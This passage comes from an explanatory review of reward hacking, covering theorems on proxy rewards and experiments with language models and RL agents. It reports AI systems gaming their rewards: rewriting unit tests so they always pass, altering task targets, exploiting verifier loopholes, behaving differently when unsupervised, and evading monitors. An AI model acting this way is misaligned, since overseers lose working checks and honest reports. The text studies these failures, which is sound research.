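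The designer still has to find the safe proxy. In an environment with two states and two actions, there are four policies that don't use randomness. Skalse and colleagues found that for each ranking without ties that a reward function could give these policies, a simpler proxy could treat exactly one pair as equal, and the pair depended on the ranking. A designer would therefore need to know a good deal about the true ranking to choose which distinction to drop. Neural-network policies, however, usually assign probabilities to actions and change them in tiny steps, so they are closer to the case the theorem covers.

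Skalse and colleagues also conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is a proxy for everything else its designer cares about, so some policy washes more dishes but does worse overall. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before using it.

Their standard is very strict, as they acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if the loss in true reward is tiny and no algorithm would ever find the worse policy.

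### When a means becomes an end

The loss can also be as large as the environment allows. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example in which the proxy rewards a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as a gardening robot waiting for spring, digging and harvesting. Waiting earns 0, digging earns −1 because it takes effort, and harvesting earns a large reward M, which we set at 20. If the robot is ready to dig, spring arrives with a small probability ε at each step, say 1 in 100. The robot can then dig once and harvest, or keep digging. After a harvest it has to wait for spring again.

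Under the best policy, the robot digs once and harvests once in each cycle. A cycle takes 102 steps on average, including 100 spent waiting. The robot earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or about 0.19 per step.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives M/20, or 1, for digging. The same cycle earns a proxy reward of 21, or about 0.21 per step, but a robot that never stops digging earns 1 per step, so the best policy under the proxy is to dig forever. That policy's true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

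| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Dig once, then harvest | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 |
| Dig forever | 1 | −1 |

The same proxy would work if spring came more often. If the chance of spring were 1 in 10, the cycle would take 12 steps and earn 1.75 proxy reward per step, so the robot would harvest as intended. The proxy fails when the chance is below 1 in 19.

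Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this environment, covering proxies that mix the reward for being in a state with the state's value as a route to later rewards. Whatever fixed share of the mixture comes from that value, the policy that maximizes the proxy digs forever if the harvest is valuable enough and spring is rare enough. They expect a similar problem wherever an agent can't often return to its goal but can easily repeat an unrewarding step towards it.

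Designers make this mistake when they add shaping rewards, as with the cycling agent that learned to ride in circles, and a learned reward model can contain it too. Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may love vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. If she dislikes them, but the reward model trained on her choice rewards vegetables as something she enjoys, the assistant will cook more of them when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream.

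Marklund and colleagues model a person who compares two possible next steps by considering everything they expect to happen after each one. A standard reward model trained on enough of these comparisons learns the long-term value of each state instead of its immediate reward. In the gardening example, an agent that maximises this learned reward digs forever. If people compare longer sequences of events, the model learns a mixture of long-term value and immediate reward.

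Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from 2018, in which Ibarz and colleagues used a reward model to train an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The reward model kept rewarding it for being in a promising position for as long as it stayed there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

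They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI rewarded for each successful minute might keep setting one-minute exercises, because a patient who recovered would stop coming and the rewards would end.

Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem in the garden. Without discounting, a robot that stays in one state doesn't change its potential, so it gets no extra reward for continuing to dig. But a reward model gives a single number that doesn't separate the reward for ends from the reward for means. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that real reward models probably don't fit their exact definition of a mixture.

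### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it agrees with the true reward in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a less strict definition of reward hacking on this agreement. The definition uses a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

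This definition of reward hacking leaves out two cases that Skalse and colleagues' definition includes. One is a policy that improves on the base policy but falls well short of the best possible. The other is a policy that maximises a reward that had no connection with the goal from the start.

In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic on a simulated motorway. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. The two rewards correlate when the cars drive as people do. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. People hardly ever block a ramp this way, so the correlation under human driving could not be used to predict the effect of doing so.

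Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy can't do too badly if it stays close enough to the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the relevant reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. To calculate it, we divide the new policy's frequency for each state-action pair by the base policy's, average these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1.

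Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.4 and the χ² divergence is 0.25. The square-root term is then 0.3, so the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain came with a divergence of 1, the square-root term would be 0.6 and the bound would be −0.25. The true reward might still have risen, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation. Their bound is slightly better, at 0.14 in the first case. They also point out that the correlation places no limit on the true reward in states that the base policy never visits. Both guarantees therefore exclude policies that enter such states, which is a serious restriction if the designer wants the system to discover something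 new.

Using the bound also requires knowing r. A designer who can't compute the true reward could ask people to judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour and estimate r from that, but the estimate would include any mistakes the judges made. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any policy achieves a positive bound. Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general. However, a designer can check the bound after training and fall back on the base policy if it isn't positive.

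Their theorem supports the usual practice of penalising change from the original policy, but it suggests a different penalty. Developers usually penalise changes in action probabilities, but over a long task, small changes in action can lead to very different states. For example, if a system gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every dose, its actions stay close to the original policy's while the patient's blood glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs. The distinction disappears when a language model gives a single reply, because no later states follow from it.

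They also prefer χ² to KL divergence because it penalises rare behaviour more heavily. If the base policy does something 1% of the time and the new policy does it 10% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.21 bits and the χ² divergence is 0.82. If the new policy does it half the time, the KL divergence rises about elevenfold, to 2.3 bits, and the χ² divergence about thirtyfold, to 24.

### Rare but enormous errors

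A KL penalty can fail completely if a proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error:

U = V + X

The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and a light tail otherwise. Wealth has a heavy tail, while human height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

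Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². The original policy then gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a million attempts. These errors average 2,000, so if training raises their chance to 1 in 100, the average proxy reward rises by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.12 bits. Larger errors can produce the same gain with a smaller KL divergence. The original policy gives an answer with an error above a million once in a trillion attempts, and raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 20 to the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.0002 bits.

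A policy can raise its average proxy reward without limit by choosing ever larger and rarer errors, even as its KL divergence from the original policy approaches zero. It then behaves almost exactly like the original policy, so its average true reward is hardly any higher unless true rewards are also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that measures become less reliable once people treat them as targets. The name is a little misleading, because the true reward doesn't have to collapse.

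Light tails prevent this. Suppose the probability of an error halves with each extra point of error. To add 20 points to the average proxy reward, the policy would need about 20 bits of KL divergence whether it used errors of 1,000 points or a million. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light-tailed proxy, limiting KL divergence also limits the average proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

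The χ² divergence is more robust in the heavy-tailed example. It is about 100 for both errors, so the policy can't avoid the penalty by choosing the rarer error. But the divergence would shrink too if the tail were heavy enough, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound assumes that rewards have a finite standard deviation.

The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that accepts any answer whose proxy score passes a threshold. If the proxy's errors have a heavy enough tail, most answers that pass a very high threshold do so because their scores contain a huge error, and their average true reward falls back to that of an ordinary answer. If the tail is light enough, the average true reward of accepted answers keeps rising with the threshold.

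Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text. They also used the larger model, which had 7 billion parameters, to score 16,000 ordinary outputs from a language model. The scores for the ordinary outputs roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random text had a heavy tail.

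They also searched for text that would get an unusually high score from the larger model. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 19 bits, but doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice probably aren't independent of the true reward. For example, a chatbot that learns to flatter people may become less honest.

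A bounded reward avoids the heavy-tail problem. For example, a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't give an enormous score to a single fabricated answer. But it can still accept fabricated answers, and although the bound limits how much the policy gains from each verifier error, it doesn't limit how often the policy exploits one.

### Gentle optimisation of a poor proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which gives the minimum information that a fixed proxy needs to be safe under full optimisation, also contains a more hopeful theorem about limited optimisation. Its third theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, begins with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the particular environment or the designer's wishes. The agent initially chooses among them at random. It then maximises

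λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the random choice

where λ sets the optimisation pressure. The theorem assumes that some of these policies may turn out to be better than others. However little information the designer is allowed to convey, there is then some proxy within that limit, and some level of pressure, that gives a higher expected true reward than choosing at random.

Suppose there are two such policies. One is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. A proxy that identifies the better policy 60% of the time contains only about 0.03 bits of information, but an agent that follows it gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. Even an agent that only tends to choose the policy with the higher proxy reward does slightly better than chance.

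So a proxy doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that every poor proxy helps, and it doesn't specify how strongly to optimize the proxy. The safety also comes largely from the initial random choice of policy, which gives no probability to any policy outside the starting group. The KL penalty for using an outside policy is therefore infinite, so the agent can choose only among policies that already looked harmless. A language model in training lacks this protection because it usually gives harmful answers at least a tiny probability, which makes the penalty finite.

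### Whether training finds the bad policy

A hackable proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from a guarantee of hacking. Some reversed pairs involve a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead. That would make the dishwashing reward hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to discover such a policy, so its failure to do so is no reason to distrust the training.

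They are more worried about simple policies that earn high true reward early in training. A designer who sees good early results may trust the proxy, and further training may then replace the good policy with one that scores higher on the proxy but earns less true reward.

The heavy-tailed policies are hard to find by trial and error. In the example above, the exploit that required the least KL divergence was an answer the original policy gives once in a trillion attempts, and training can't reinforce an answer the policy never produces. Kwa and colleagues accept that the result depends on how training proceeds, and think training is more likely to increase the proxy reward and the KL divergence together than to settle on a nearly unchanged policy.

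The gardening robot's mistake is much easier to find through ordinary exploration. The robot has to dig before it can harvest, so it will first discover the proxy reward for digging. The boat in CoastRunners likewise reached its targets long before it could have learned to finish a race.

A system that can reason may also find exploits that are rare under random search, so their rarity offers less protection. Random search would take a very long time to produce the exact exploit code that makes a test suite report success, but a model that reads the test suite can work out that code in a few steps.

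### Whether reward becomes the system's aim

All of this treats the agent as moving towards higher proxy reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is often the wrong way to think about a trained system. The argument concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly and don't use the reward to plan. In these algorithms, reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations may have nothing to do with reward.

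Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network has been recognising rubbish and moving its arm, so training strengthens those abilities. Later, the robot becomes able to understand what the button does. Turner sees no reason why the robot would then want to press the button itself. Doing so would train it to press the button again, and a robot that cares about clearing rubbish could foresee that it would stop clearing rubbish as a result.

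Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that want reward. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Selection also can't distinguish wanting reward from wanting anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things.

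Theorems also show that certain algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these theorems depend on the agent exploring enough, and that a real-world robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner also claims that a reward needn't express what the designer wants. Its purpose is to produce a good policy, and a reward that ranks outcomes wrongly may do that well, as the thirst penalty did in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Hackability therefore isn't always a defect in a training signal. A designer could use a hackable reward for a while, stop, and keep a policy that behaves well.

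But Turner's advice to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise goes further than the argument supports. If the argument is right, a system is less likely to want reward for its own sake, but training can still strengthen the wrong behaviour. An agent rewarded for steering a boat in circles learns to do so, whether or not it has any concept of reward.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, replies that whether reward is the target depends on how a system chooses its actions. A direct optimiser compares possible plans when it has to act and picks the one with the highest expected reward, so reward is its target by construction. An amortised optimiser does most of its optimising during training and then applies what it learned, as a person does when driving a familiar route. Turner's argument fits that kind of system. AlphaZero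 combined the two by using a neural network to guide its search. The essay predicts that advanced AI will also combine them, relying mostly on learned habits.

This reply narrows Turner's claim without refuting it. It also shows that the earlier theorems apply most directly to planners that search widely for the highest proxy reward, which come closest to the ideal optimiser in Marklund and colleagues' work. A network that no longer learns after training isn't explicitly maximising anything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges this but leaves open when such networks are safe, since they may still behave as if they were pursuing a goal.

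*Two notions of a goal* adds that learning and acting are neatly separate only when training has an end. If a system keeps learning while it works, as people do, reward keeps changing what it tends to do. It can therefore learn a new exploit from further reward even after passing its tests, which a frozen model can't do.

Language models that reason before they answer fit neither category well. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* regards written reasoning as a very basic form of planning. A model can use it to consider several approaches and choose the one most likely to pass a test. The network that produces the reasoning is still a learned policy, but the reasoning can include a search for a higher score.

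One of Turner's premises is also weaker for these models. Turner's robot learned to handle rubbish before it had any information about its reward, so training had no reasoning about reward to strengthen. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and test suites before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons that a grader checks only three inputs, writes code for those three and gets full marks, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner noted in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model would change the initial computations in ways the essay hadn't analysed.

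Turner's more basic point still holds, because such a model need not be aiming for reward. Its goal may be to pass the tests, please the user or simply finish, and any of these could lead to the same code. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. To identify one, an experimenter would have to offer a system that choice in many different situations, because ordinary cheating on a test doesn't reveal the system's goal.

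The designer's next step should depend on the model's goal. If the goal is only for its code to pass, a more thorough test suite may be enough to make the model write working code. A model whose goal is the reward itself would also have a reason to interfere with the program that records the score.

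## Controlled experiments in which researchers hold the true reward

To measure how far a proxy reward has drifted from the true reward, an experimenter needs to know both. The true reward is unavailable for most real tasks, so experimenters build a stand-in for it, called a gold reward. They train a policy on the proxy and score its behaviour on both rewards. They keep the gold reward out of training because a policy that learned from it would no longer show the effect of training on the proxy alone.

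Some experimenters simplify the task until a short program can compute the true reward, as in the cleaning gridworld, where the score counted only dirt in the bin. This makes the gold reward exact, but only for a toy task. Others keep a realistic task, such as answering questions, and use a large reward model's scores as the gold reward. Because that model also makes errors, these experiments measure only how far the proxy departs from the model's scores.

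### Over-optimising a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, as their gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.

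The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which selects the answer with the highest proxy reward out of n. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. They found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

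best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The coefficient α describes how strongly optimisation raises it, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. The KL divergence is measured in nats, units based on natural logarithms, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-n gain is then d − 0.2d², which reaches its maximum of α²/4β = 1.25 at d = α/2β = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, or about 9 bits. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain peaks when the proxy is used to select from about 1,400 answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers.

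The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gain there is βd, or 1.8. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and then to lower it. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

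Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger models could withstand more optimization.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, but the tornado's gold score was −0.34. The decline is an average over many questions, so a single question may not follow it. From 30,000 answers to this riddle, the proxy picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

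Kwa and colleagues' results imply that independent errors with light enough tails can't explain why the gold reward falls. For example, if the errors and the gold reward follow bell curves of the same width, half of any gain in proxy reward is, on average, a gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens because the proxy is unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The gold reward's rise before its peak is consistent with Marklund and colleagues' theorem that gentle optimisation of a poor proxy can help.

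In these experiments, the KL penalty, a common safeguard, didn't raise the gold reward achievable at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold reward also can't reveal a mismatch between the labels and what people want. If InstructGPT's raters preferred answers that only looked right, the gold model learned to score those answers highly too, and a policy at the peak of the gold-reward curve could already be misleading its users. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so they may have shared some errors, which would make the measured gap between gold and proxy rewards too small.

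### More comparisons and more accurate judges

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold reward, but they had no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They find that the highest attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling. If a developer has few comparisons, letting the policy move further from the original gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

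They proved this for a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. They then tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

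The gain grows very slowly. If it is proportional to √log M, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the formula still needs to be tested under reinforcement learning.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that judge which of two short stories is better. Their gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs of stories. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict while others gave one immediately.

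At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on stories written by people more often than the judges that answered immediately did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak Elo rating (the system used in chess) from the gold judge. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge reached 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with the immediate judge reached 961.

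The same reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 83% of pairs. Before its special training it had agreed on 60%, but a policy trained with that earlier version finished higher, at 542. Razin and colleagues had already proved that accuracy alone doesn't make a judge good for training a policy, because the spread of its scores matters too. The result may also reflect a difference in the stories being judged. Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on stories written by people, but during training the judges scored stories that the policy was learning to write for high scores from them.

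The two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

### More capable agents with faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

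Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward. For five of the nine proxies they also earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size. One of these proxies rewarded average speed on a motorway, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' example. Only the larger networks kept a car waiting on the ramp instead of letting it merge, so a designer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning.

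Capabilities other than size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. Reward hacking occurred even though the proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases.

The other four proxies did not cause this harm. For example, one version of Riverraid rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

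The count of five also depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but many patients would prefer the policy that scored well on the proxy.

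Later experiments confirmed that language models can learn to exploit faults in a reward, but the relationship between this exploitation and model size was much less regular than in earlier experiments.

### The same model with two verifiers

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, isolated the effect of a faulty reward by training the same language model twice and changing only the verifier. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a logical rule that explains which go east. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The model could instead take a shortcut and write "train 0 goes east", which repeats the example without explaining it.

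The weaker verifier applies the rule to the trains in the question and checks their directions, so it accepts both answers. The better verifier first renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works, but the shortcut fails because there is no longer a train called train 0.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, for about 500 steps each, one with the weaker verifier and one with the better verifier. Both verifiers' scores for the first copy rose together until about step 250. Then the weaker verifier's score kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points, with a maximum reward of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the second copy.

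This is strong evidence that the weaker verifier caused the shortcuts, because only that verifier rewards them. There was only one run for each verifier, so chance may have affected the size of the gap.

The better verifier is still a proxy. A rule could list the colour and length of every car in each eastbound train without finding what the trains have in common, and it would pass even after the renaming. Helff and colleagues could close the loophole they had identified, but renaming doesn't prevent every kind of memorised answer.

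Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these tasks to finished models. None of the models trained without verifiable rewards took a shortcut, but neither did two Olmo 3 models trained with them. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13 shortcuts. These results only partly support their conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of those models had this training.

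### A few cheating examples in earlier training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a shortcut only after a model has tried it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) investigated whether earlier training can cause those first attempts.

In Khalifa and colleagues' task, based on the game Countdown, a model has to combine numbers to reach a target. From 3, 5 and 8, for example, it can reach 64 with (3 + 5) × 8. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for its answer, and another with a test that checks the answer. It can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the gold reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. A model can therefore cheat by changing the target to 16 and answering 3 + 5 + 8, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers chose this loophole because models had tampered with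 tests during training at frontier laboratories.

The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game despite the faulty reward.

Developers often train a model on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had cheated in fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%. Several models that had not cheated under reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat when they were first trained on these solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of problems.

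When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, the same model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the problems. Both runs used the same faulty reward, so the difference came from a tiny share of the examples. Removing them required the gold reward only once, before reinforcement learning began.

In another test, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. When 5% of the examples did, a small Qwen model then cheated about 19% of the time. With 10% or 20%, it cheated about half the time. A small Llama model reached a cheating rate of about 80% in every case, but took longer with fewer cheating examples.

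The examples also affected how the models cheated. The Qwen model that reached 96% almost always rewrote the test. Another model, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead.

Some of the cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. On a standard set called HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues measured the share of solutions passing the visible tests that did so by cheating, for example by storing the expected answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 3% before any of the training to 38% after it. These figures are less certain than those for Countdown because they rely on a language model to identify cheating, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial.

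### Loopholes that training does not find

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a much larger effort to make models cheat, which mostly failed. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each kind had its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier supplied the gold reward. One faulty verifier accepted any program that contained a particular comment. Another let a program alter the inputs that the verifier would use to calculate the correct answers. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could, in principle, work out the loophole.

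EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters under many variations, including changes to the training settings, changes to the mixture of loopholes and a second attempt after feedback. The models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' scores grew five times more slowly than the reward. Even that gap overstated the cheating, because many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty verifier's tests had missed.

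EleutherAI then directly taught several models to use exploits, training them on 371 examples of 13 kinds and testing them on 13 other kinds. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to cheat, each finding about 35% of the exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used less than 5%.

This result fits with *Countdown-Code*, in which six of eight models stayed honest under reinforcement learning alone. It also suggests why the experiments disagree. In the train task, repeating the labels is an obvious strategy. In Countdown, the model can see the test file, and the worked examples show how to change it. EleutherAI's models had to work out most of the loopholes from hints, and if they rarely did so, training had little to reinforce.

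Researchers who plant a loophole in a reward can learn whether a model finds it during training, but not how often real rewards contain loopholes that are equally easy to find. If the model does not find it, that result is also hard to generalise, because a different model or loophole may give a different result. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, describes models that learned to exploit flaws in the monitors meant to catch them. It also stresses the need to repeat experiments with different random seeds.

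### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid puzzles from 2017 so that language models can play them as text. Each puzzle has an observed reward, used in training, and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. The two are the same in four of the nine puzzles, which helps to separate failures caused by faulty rewards from other failures.

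In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps, but the agent is rewarded for crossing arrows in the right direction, which it can also do by stepping back and forth over one arrow. A hidden score measures what the designer wants. Before reinforcement learning, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of observed reward by going back and forth, but their hidden score was close to 0.

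In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden square. The observed reward includes a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes the penalty. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The proxy was faulty but still useful, because training also raised the hidden score from near its minimum.

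Çağatan and Zhao attribute both results to a failure to explore, in which the models found an easy reward and stopped looking for a better one. This explanation fits Boat Race, where completing laps would have earned up to about 50 points of observed reward, so a more thorough search for proxy reward would have led to the behaviour the designer wanted. But it doesn't fit Absent Supervisor, because the forbidden route earns the most observed reward when nobody is watching, and more exploration would only give the models more evidence of that.

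This may be why their remedies didn't help there. They tried crediting individual steps, asking the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding more varied output, but none of these adds the missing penalty to the reward.

Models can also fail when the reward is correct. In Island Navigation, where the observed reward and hidden score are the same, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, which ended the game early and avoided the small penalty for each further step. They would have scored much more by reaching the goal, so the failure was in learning.

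Çağatan and Zhao also tested large models without training them on the puzzles, but those results are harder to interpret because the prompts gave the grid and the possible moves without stating the goal. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9, which rose to 22 when it was told to complete laps. A related model that reasons at length scored 48 without that instruction. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing goal was not the main problem, but stating it closed more than half of the gap between these two models.

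A high hidden score can also be misleading. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent lets people switch it off, the reasoning model scored very well. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it. The score was exact, but it didn't measure whether the model was willing to let people stop it.

### Optimising the instructions

A developer can also increase proxy reward by rewriting a model's instructions, without changing its parameters. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used one language model to do a task and a second to rewrite the first model's instructions. The second model read a sample of answers with their rewards, proposed new instructions and kept those that raised the reward.

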